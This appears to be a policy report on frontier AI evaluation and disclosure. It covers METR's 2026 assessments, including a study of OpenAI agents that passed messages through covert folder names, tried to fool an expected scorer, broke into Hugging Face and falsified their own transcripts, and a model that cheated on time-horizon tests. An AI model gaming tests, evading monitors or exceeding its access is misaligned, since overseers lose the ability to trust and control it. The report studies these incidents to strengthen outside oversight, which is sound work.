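METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a research organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and usually publishes the terms it worked under. All four cases below involve METR, so they show what a well-connected evaluator can get rather than what evaluators typically get.

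| What METR assessed in 2026 | Time | Access | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (February to March) | Four-week window | Most capable internal models, their raw reasoning, confidential company information | Companies could withdraw silently and remove confidential details |
| Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents (reported in March) | One person for three weeks | Direct testing of internal monitoring and security systems | Covered only some of the systems |
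| GPT-5.6 Sol, before its release (June) | Not published | Final version, a "railfree" version, raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire | Cheating spoiled the main measurement; OpenAI could block some conclusions |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face (July to August) | Three people for six days on site | About 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries, talks with nine researchers | Seven agreed questions; no access to the main model |

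METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether agents working inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concludes that agents could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it very robust against security measures. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier agreements. But any company could have withdrawn without any announcement before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company did, just as they can't tell why a New York employer has published no audit.

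METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, though a customer choosing between them would have found those useful. It explains that its work depends on good relationships with the companies.

During a three-week placement at Anthropic, a METR employee could attack safeguards instead of reading about them. METR reports that the employee found several new vulnerabilities. An Anthropic employee had suggested the exercise.

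In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success, which is far beyond what the tests can measure reliably. Discarding the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust.

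METR still concluded that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that the model didn't reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that can improve itself. After the independent measurement failed, METR based these conclusions on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential details, and says it didn't change its conclusions in response to the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

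METR is funded by donations. Developers don't pay it a fee for these assessments, but they do give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

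### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the attack and the terms of the investigation.

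OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to reach a hidden piece of data, called the flag. The designers of ExploitGym estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be hacked in the intended way. Agents with impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store, and some discovered that they could leave messages there by creating folders with long names.

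Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. Instead of just submitting them, they spent days looking for ways to fool a scorer they expected to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had used the wrong method. OpenAI had no such check, so a calculated flag would have earned full marks.

On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. By the next afternoon, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 1,200 agents used the message board during the week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

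### What records the investigators received

The original plan was a two-day visit at the end of July. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and received about 200 more during the visit. A transcript records an agent's actions and reasoning, and is often millions of words or word fragments long. They received the complete copy of the message board late on the last day. In their first draft, they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, partly because they didn't know how much was missing.

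On a second visit, they estimated this by picking messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the author of only three of 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. OpenAI had chosen these transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, so even a reasonable search had missed most of the evidence.

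For a third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for any agent that had used the board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts. This time, the investigators could identify the likely author of 99 out of 100 random messages. Because some transcripts had gaps, the investigators estimate that they had a little over 90 per cent of the activity.

The extra records changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They also discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in a project, was the name of an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

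OpenAI had at first declined to collect broader records because this would take substantial extra time, but it offered more after reading drafts that described what was missing. Microsoft and Google had a similar reason to fix problems before the Dutch government published its reports. But OpenAI may also have wanted the answers for itself, since its staff were still investigating. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed the company's analysis.

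### What they established about behaviour and motive

The transcripts included the agents' unedited reasoning, so the investigators could look for motives, meaning reasons an agent wrote down before acting. They had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. For about 60 of the 100, the main motive was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30 it was to get solutions or transcripts.

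This finding changed the public account of the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had relayed OpenAI's earlier explanation that the agents broke in to steal solutions. Hiding the solutions better might stop agents from breaking in for the answers, but not from breaking in to learn how they will be graded. The finding is tentative, because the two motives were often hard to separate and the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail.

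Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. Such refusals were rare. One agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried.

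A model's written reasoning can leave out a motive, as Google's accidental penalty showed. According to the investigators, OpenAI tries not to train its models on their own reasoning, which makes these transcripts more reliable evidence. But readers can check little of that reasoning, because OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only 30 extracts of the original text, while their private report had more than 100.

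### What they could not check

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The investigators couldn't query the model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may be a sensible precaution, but it meant that the investigators couldn't rerun the exercises without the impossible ones, or with less time, to see whether the model would still cheat.

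OpenAI chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from 7 July or later. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they broke into more of OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had added about whether ExploitGym itself contributed to the behaviour. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI's report covers a longer period, and the company brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. Wijk and colleagues didn't see that report before publication or check its claims.

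The agents may also have altered the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain falsified records of what a command did. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but a skilled falsification would be much harder to spot. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The investigators saw no sign that an agent had successfully deleted messages, but they can't rule it out.

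Nobody could have read that much material in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. The same model had run about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. It made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent gave malicious code a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators didn't notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but aren't confident that they would have. They also had enough access to run several searches of the full set of transcripts, but too little time to read the results properly.

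OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their editing and redaction decisions.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong argued about whether *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* counts as an independent investigation. One objected that the team was far too small and its scope too narrow. Another pointed out that OpenAI could edit the report and refuse future access, and wanted outside investigators to have powers like those of US transport accident investigators. Others replied that OpenAI had let the team return twice, and that the report was much better than a company's account alone. The objection about scope is the most serious.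 Readers seem to have lost fairly little to the redactions, but the agreed questions excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and an outside opinion on that would have been especially valuable.

### Four levels of assurance

The four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 differ in time, access and cost.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
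|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, written reasoning, output probabilities, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
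| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Compromised monitoring tools; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first level 1 audits. The costs are loose estimates. Computing alone for the Hugging Face investigation would have cost about $400,000 if OpenAI hadn't provided it free.

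That investigation doesn't fit any of the four levels. The investigators had more revealing records than a level 1 auditor would normally see, but six days is less time than an audit at any level takes, and they had to rely on OpenAI for facts such as which models it had meant to release.

Higher levels require auditors to look at the whole company, because an accurate report on one model can give a misleading picture of the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". That summer, for example, METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. By OpenAI's account, an agent first gained administrator access to the internal software store the same day. Twelve days later, agents set up the message board they would use in the attack, and most of them ran on a model that METR's evaluation hadn't covered. METR had been right that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour,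 but its evaluation couldn't show what the other model would do.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, and could benefit if such audits became normal. They nonetheless acknowledge that participation is currently voluntary and that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Even an evaluator with a good method can use it only if the developer agrees.

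### Evaluators' own standards

METR used to avoid the word "audit", and wrote in an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it had not intended to claim to be auditing anything or providing meaningful oversight. It now has fixed rules for assessing companies. It takes no payment from the company, discloses conflicts of interest it can't remove, and states at the top of its recent reports whether redactions affected the conclusions.

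Evaluators are also starting to agree on common rules. Brundage and colleagues mention a new AI Evaluator Forum. METR staff contributed to STREAM, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). STREAM is a standard for what companies should publish to show that their evaluations are rigorous, and so far it focuses on chemical and biological risks. After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that companies log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' findings.

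METR's rules mostly govern what readers learn about an evaluation, and leave the amount of access to negotiation. An evaluator could instead refuse any job that doesn't include a minimum amount of time and records. That would stop companies from getting good publicity for a token inspection. But if the investigators had turned down OpenAI's first offer of two days, they might never have received the 1,200 transcripts.

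### Whether the record of impact assessments carries over

The record of impact assessments is useful as evidence of what happens when an assessor needs information that only the supplier has. Its failure rates don't apply to safety evaluation, because many weak DPIAs came from people completing a compulsory form with a poor template, whereas METR's researchers specialise in the subject and chose to do the work.

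In that respect, METR is in a weaker position than the hospital, which can at least refuse to buy the hiring tool. METR isn't a customer, and OpenAI could have decided against any outside investigation. METR can offer a developer a credible opinion, and it can say publicly what it was unable to check.

Like DPIAs, safety evaluations also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues report that companies frequently update their systems without giving evaluators a chance to assess the changes. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous if the developer adds a tool or relaxes a filter. For the ExploitGym runs, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop GPT-5.6 Sol from helping with cyberattacks. The investigators think these filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. An evaluator who tested only the public version, with its filters on, could have underestimated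 what the model would do in OpenAI's own tests.

Summaries can also hide uncertainty. OpenAI states in the system card for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, that Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning that it behaves more as its developers intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. METR had warned in June that a fall in visible misbehaviour could be a bad sign if models had learned to evade detection. The lower count might reflect better behaviour, better concealment or both. OpenAI does mention that models' awareness of being tested limits the results, but a reader who remembers only "half as many" will miss that uncertainty, just as a reader of Canada's form can miss the uncertainty behind a zero.

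A DPIA mostly covers what a system does with data, while a safety evaluation often covers what a model could do if somebody tried hard enough. The supplier can often look up how long it keeps a CV, but no document at OpenAI would show which of METR's three time horizons is right, and the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. Scoring unknowns as the worst case therefore works less well for safety evaluations, since it can't produce a measurement that nobody knows how to make.

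AI developers' ignorance of their own systems sets them apart from other companies less than it first appears. OpenAI didn't know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, and it said it couldn't feasibly reconstruct the time of every action. Facebook's engineers likewise couldn't trace personal data through their systems. In both cases, the company would have answered a questionnaire with its mistaken beliefs, and somebody had to search the records instead.

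Disclosure can be more dangerous with AI models than with ordinary software. Publishing the prompts that bring out a model's ability to help with a weapon could help someone build one, and giving more people access to its weights makes theft more likely. Some suppliers of ordinary software also have security concerns, as Google did about its logs. But the reason given for most redactions in the Hugging Face report was intellectual property, which is similar to NEC's reason for keeping its training data secret. Evaluators should ask which reason applies. A security risk may justify keeping a detail from the public, but the developer can often still show it to a few people under strict conditions.

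The attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing a model it didn't plan to release, so an assessment due at release, the nearest counterpart to a DPIA, would never have taken place. The test exercises helped cause the attack because so many of them were impossible to complete. Developers therefore need to assess the risks of internal use, including the risks of testing whether a model is dangerous.

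Several practices from impact assessments remain useful despite these differences. Nas and Terra marked one of Google's risks as mitigated on the basis of Google's statement alone, and Wijk and colleagues similarly write "OpenAI stated" where they couldn't check a fact. METR published three time horizons instead of choosing one, which is like giving a range for an incomplete Canadian score. Retesting each new version, as the Dutch testers do, would also help with AI models if developers allowed it.

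Impact assessors could also learn from the Hugging Face investigation, whose investigators measured how complete the supplied records were. A bias auditor in New York could ask 100 job applicants for their confirmation emails and look for them in the employer's spreadsheet. If only 30 were there, the auditor would know not to trust a ratio calculated from the spreadsheet. The check works only if the names come from a source the employer didn't select, like the complete message board that the investigators could compare with the transcripts OpenAI chose.

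## What disclosure rules bring into view

A disclosure rule makes a company or public body describe its own system in writing, so that outsiders can judge the system without inspecting it. Disclosure is cheap, and one document can serve thousands of readers. But they learn only what the rule requires, and unless somebody checks the description, they have to trust whoever wrote it.

### Canada's federal AI register

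Das and colleagues analysed all 409 entries in Canada's register, which come from 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies. They first counted systems by intended user, developer, status and use of personal data. They then read the descriptions and sorted them using ADMAPS, an existing framework for studying algorithms in government. ADMAPS covers the algorithm and its uncertainty, the organisation's resources, training and legal rules, and the judgement that staff exercise. They also noted topics that the entries left out.

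About 86 per cent of the systems are for government employees, often to save time or clear backlogs, but a tool that only staff use can still affect the public. The border agency's Fuzzy Search, for example, flags high-risk travellers and goods, and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags, so a reader can't tell whether an officer may ignore a flag or must send the traveller for further screening.

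The entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its mistakes. Some describe the system as a pilot or an experiment, others stress its accuracy and reliability, and still others mention no limitations. Almost a quarter don't specify what data the system uses.

The fields that Das and colleagues list include a system's users, status, capabilities, data sources, results and vendor, but not training, error rates or human review. Staff may therefore have had training that an entry doesn't mention. A department could fill in every field honestly and still tell readers little about how people use the system. Poor DPIA templates had the same effect, and the remedy in both cases is to add the missing questions.

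Das and colleagues acknowledge that their study has limits. They could analyse only what the register contains, so they learned nothing about undocumented systems or what staff do in practice. Their coding involved interpretation, and a different framework might have highlighted other things. They settled disagreements by discussion and didn't calculate how often the coders agreed. The counts are therefore more reliable than judgements such as whether an entry plays down uncertainty.

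A register can also leave out whole systems. Chinook, a tool used in processing Canadian visa and permit applications, doesn't appear by name, and Das and colleagues couldn't tell whether officials had excluded it or listed it under another name. They could spot the gap because Chinook was already controversial, but they might never notice that an unknown system was missing. Similarly, Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City documented a record number of algorithmic tools in March, but that the state comptroller found it still had no complete inventory and relied on agencies to report their own tools.

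### What frontier developers must disclose

California (2025) enacted SB 53, a disclosure law for frontier developers that took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and put most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

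The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

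| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish how the developer approaches ten topics | Publish "in detail" how it handles the same ten topics | Give it to the EU's AI Office; publish a summary only where needed to assess or reduce risks |
| Test results | Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | Same | Give the AI Office all relevant results, the methods and samples of inputs and outputs |
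| Outside evaluators | Summarise the extent of their involvement | Same | Describe their access and resources, attach available reports, or justify having no evaluator |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and legal requirements | Same | For reports on models, only what national security law requires; public summaries may leave out more |

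The two American laws are very similar. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes their frameworks and transparency reports as identical, although New York adds the words "in detail". New York's bill (New York State Senate, 2026) also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which can add reporting requirements.

Under both laws, a large developer that releases a new or substantially modified model must publish a transparency report summarising "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer could arguably comply by writing that two outside organisations had tested the model, without naming them or describing what they had seen. Readers would then not know whether the tests could have found much.

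The EU code requires far more disclosure. A developer must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. It must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so the AI Office can compare the developer's summary with some of the raw material. But if 2 per cent of a model's answers had a serious fault, five random samples would miss it about 90 per cent of the time (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). The AI Office can ask for more, and 200 samples would miss the fault less than 2 per cent of the time.

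Outsiders will see much less of this material than the AI Office will. The office also needs enough people to read it. In a statement published with the code, the experts who led the drafting supported expanding the AI safety unit to 100 staff.

Neither American law requires an official to check a transparency report before the developer publishes it. The state attorney general can sue afterward. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, while in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but both laws exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that doesn't know what its own agents are doing, as happened at OpenAI in July, could therefore publish a false statement without breaking this rule.

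### Models and incidents outside the public reports

The transparency reports cover only models that a developer makes available to others. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was for internal research, so neither law would have required a public report on it. Large developers must instead send the state a summary of their assessments of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

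*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that a developer could understate risks in its reports if no outsider can check them. It argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because regulators could use the written record if a claim later proved false. That is a good reason to require reports, but someone still has to discover that the claim was false, which usually takes evidence from outside the report.

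The rules on reporting incidents also cover less than they appear to. In both American laws, a "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring can count without such harm, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

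A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably have to qualify under that exception. The agents falsified some of their own records, but lawyers could argue about whether this was enough. The EU code fits better because it sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches and expressly includes cyberattacks.

### How developers' documents score

Researchers have graded several kinds of document that developers publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

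Low scores are less surprising in an industry that has been writing such documents for only a few years. But a company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would score 54 per cent, so companies could close much of the gap by adopting existing practices. The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, and a company might do more or less than it promises.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 companies on 100 indicators, from training data to a model's effects on the economy. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, but the two averages aren't directly comparable because the indicators had changed and companies had been added. Still, some companies did disclose less than before. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, published how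 much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

Most companies published plenty of test results but gave readers little help in judging them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the test questions may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) rated xAI very differently. They used an automated system to score the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total. Documentation from xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic met about 80 per cent of the requirements, while most providers scored below 60 per cent. Safety testing and critical risks made up 45 per cent of the total score, whereas Wan and colleagues also graded many matters unrelated to safety. A company can therefore look open or secretive depending on the questions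 asked, so a transparency score is hard to interpret without knowing them.

Even detailed disclosures can be hard to compare. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examined what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish about whether people can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. All three received only a "partial" mark in the category that included third-party access. Anthropic also defines and measures some of the main concepts differently, so readers can't directly compare its results with OpenAI's.

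### Changes that developers don't announce

A reader who relies on a safety framework also needs to know when its commitments change. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected, for example, what a commitment covered, how binding it was or what would trigger it. Zhu then checked whether a reader could have learned of each change from the developer's own account of the revision.

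Eight of the revisions came with a written account, and these eight revisions contained 392 material changes. The accounts omitted 118 of the changes (30 per cent). For another 134, they gave the general type of commitment but not what had happened to it. Readers could therefore identify only 140 changes (36 per cent) from the accounts alone.

In one revision, Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubling from its threshold for AI that speeds up research, leaving the phrase "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI replaced a commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access with a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and did not mention this in its 12-item list of changes.

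Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The frameworks also gained 173 new commitments, and including these lowers the share to 48 per cent. Of the weakened commitments, 70 per cent were not identified in the accounts, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthened ones. This doesn't prove that anybody meant to hide the weakened commitments, since the people who write these accounts may be more interested in what they have added.

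Zhu's main figures exclude five revisions for which Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full. The marked-up copy showed all five of its material changes, but the accompanying written accounts did not identify two of them. Anthropic did not publish a marked-up copy for its largest revision, and the written account of that revision omitted 27 of 86 material changes.

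Zhu was the only human coder and used AI models for the first pass and the reliability checks. The models' coding often differed from Zhu's on whether an account had fully or only partly announced a change. In a sample of 50 items, the share of unidentified changes was 58 per cent under Zhu's coding and 52 and 55 per cent under that of two other models. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the main result doesn't depend on one coder's reading.

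### Five things a reader needs to know

Assessments throughout this record are hard to interpret because they omit basic facts about how the assessor reached the result. Five fields would fill most of these gaps, but current rules only partly require them.

| Field | Example of the problem | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version assessed | A supplier can replace the model after the test | The released model's date, but not which version the testers used | Comparison of scores across model versions |
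| Access granted | New York's published bias audits typically didn't state it | Only the extent of outside involvement | Required for internal and outside testers |
| Information refused | The ICO couldn't tell exactly what Microsoft had withheld | Only redactions from published documents | No separate entry |
| Unanswered questions | A zero on Canada's form can mean low risk or no information | No separate entry | Uncertainties about use, and information missing from incident reports |
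| Changes since | Readers of safety frameworks miss weakened promises | A new framework and justification within 30 days; a new report for a substantially modified model | A log of how and why the document changed, with a version number and date |

The biggest gap in the disclosure rules concerns information that developers refuse to give evaluators. Both American laws require developers to describe and justify their redactions, but that covers only what they withhold from the public. If an evaluator asked for the model's written reasoning and never received it, there would be nothing to redact. The EU code's description of access might reveal such a refusal, but no rule requires a list of what the evaluator requested and didn't get.

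Such a list should also give the reason each item is missing, because an entry marked only "not available" doesn't show whether the supplier refused to answer or didn't know.

Disclosures of changes also need detail. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a justification for material changes to a framework, and the EU code requires an account of how and why the framework changed. A developer could meet either requirement with a general statement about making its safeguards more flexible. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the framework would take little work, but readers would still have to decide which edits mattered.

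*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format with several of these fields, including whether the tested model differs from the released one and what restricted access or publication. The format also covers unreported evaluations, which would help readers spot a developer that runs ten tests and publishes the best three.

Every developer should use the same names for these fields. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the documentation of five frontier models and 100 models on Hugging Face. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. A person can usually work out what a heading means, but comparing dozens of documents this way takes a long time.

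### Vague drafting

One objection to these laws is that they encourage developers to promise less. California and New York can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, so a lawyer has good reason to replace "we will pause" with "we may consider pausing". Stelling and colleagues found that most companies already used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions. Such wording makes a broken promise hard to prove, though some flexibility is sensible when nobody knows what the next model will be able to do.

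The five fields are less vulnerable to this because they mostly cover things that have already happened. An evaluator either had access to the model's written reasoning or didn't, so a developer can't easily defend a false answer as a matter of judgement. New York's new office could also use its rule-making power to specify the fields. Promises about the future would still need clear thresholds and consequences.

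Filling in extra fields takes staff time. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* doesn't estimate the cost of the reports it proposes, but says each should be fairly cheap once a developer has set up the process, because the developer can reuse material it already produces. These fields should also be fairly cheap to fill in, since an evaluator's emails and contract already contain most of the answers.

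### Protecting secrets

Publication can expose trade secrets or help attackers, but a disclosure form can record that information exists without revealing it. Customers can learn a great deal about an evaluation from the statement "The evaluator asked for the training data and did not receive it," which reveals almost nothing to competitors.

Under the EU code, the regulator receives a report with more sensitive detail than the public version. The American laws let developers decide what to redact but require them to keep the original text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether a redaction was justified. Without that check, readers can't tell whether a redaction protects sensitive information, such as a password, or hides an embarrassing result.

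*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators, rather than developers, control the content of the evaluators' public reports. Developers would have narrow rights to redact, and evaluators would state whether the redactions affected their conclusions, as METR already does. This statement can't replace the missing evidence, but the evaluator making it has seen that evidence.

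## Legal and technical ways to give assessors access

An evaluator who depends on a developer's permission sees only what the developer is willing to show. Some contracts and laws now give outsiders a right to see more, but they differ in who gets that right and for what purpose.

| Source of the right | Who may ask | For what | If the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR contract terms | The customer, or an auditor it appoints | Information and inspections on data protection | The customer can enforce the contract or complain to the regulator |
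| Canada's directive | The federal government, or outsiders it authorises | Proprietary software, to examine and test | The government has the usual remedies for breach of contract |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | The platform's yearly auditor | All relevant data, premises and answers to questions | The European Commission can fine the platform up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Approved researchers, through a national regulator | Data for studying risks to society | Same |
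| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission, or experts it appoints | A general-purpose AI model, including source code | The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer's yearly auditor, from 2028 | "All materials reasonably necessary" for the audit | The state can seek up to $1 million for a missing audit, and $3 million for later violations |

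### Rights in a contract

The hospital should already have the right to audit how the software company handles applicants' data, because the GDPR requires their contract to allow audits by the hospital or an auditor it appoints. The company must put the same data protection duties into its contract with the model's owner, and is liable to the hospital if the owner breaks them.

Under its right to inspect, the hospital could find out how long the owner keeps CVs, but it couldn't test whether the tool marks applicants down for career breaks, because the right covers only data protection. The right is also hard to enforce against a much larger company. For example, Microsoft wouldn't show the Scottish police its transfer risk assessments, even though it was their data processor.

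The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive on automated decisions requires any department that uses proprietary software for such decisions to obtain every released version of it. The government must also keep the right to access and test the system, and to bring in outsiders to review it. With these terms in the contract, a supplier could no longer cite a trade secret to withhold its algorithm from the government.

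However, the right to test applies only when the government needs access for a specific audit, investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case. The list doesn't include the algorithmic impact assessment, though a department might argue that "examination" covers it. A supplier might disagree, so the right may not help with the unknown answers that lower a system's score.

The clause also suits software that a supplier can deliver. If the grant tool sends applications to a language model on another company's servers, the supplier can't hand over a model it doesn't own. The department would also need the supplier to get access rights from the model's owner.

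A department that leaves the clause out of a contract faces the government's internal penalties, which don't affect the supplier. The directive doesn't require departments to publish how often they use the right, so outsiders can't routinely find out whether any supplier has had to open up its software. The clause is still worth having, because a department can negotiate access far more easily before it signs than after something goes wrong. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments also write audits of frontier developers into their purchasing rules, especially for health and defence.

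### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company meets its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing the risks its service creates for society.

Under Article 37, the company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer questions, orally or in writing. The company can require secrecy, but not in a way that hampers the audit. New York's bias auditors, who have no right to a vendor's records, would benefit from a similar right of access. The Act also bars the auditor from selling the company related services in the year before or after the audit and from accepting a fee that depends on the result, though the company still chooses the auditor.

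An auditor who can't examine something, or can't reach a conclusion about it, must explain why in the report. In the first reports, which platforms published in late 2024, some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. A missing conclusion can therefore mean that the platform didn't provide the evidence or that the auditor held back because of an investigation. Counting missing conclusions without reading the explanations could make a platform seem secretive when it was only under investigation.

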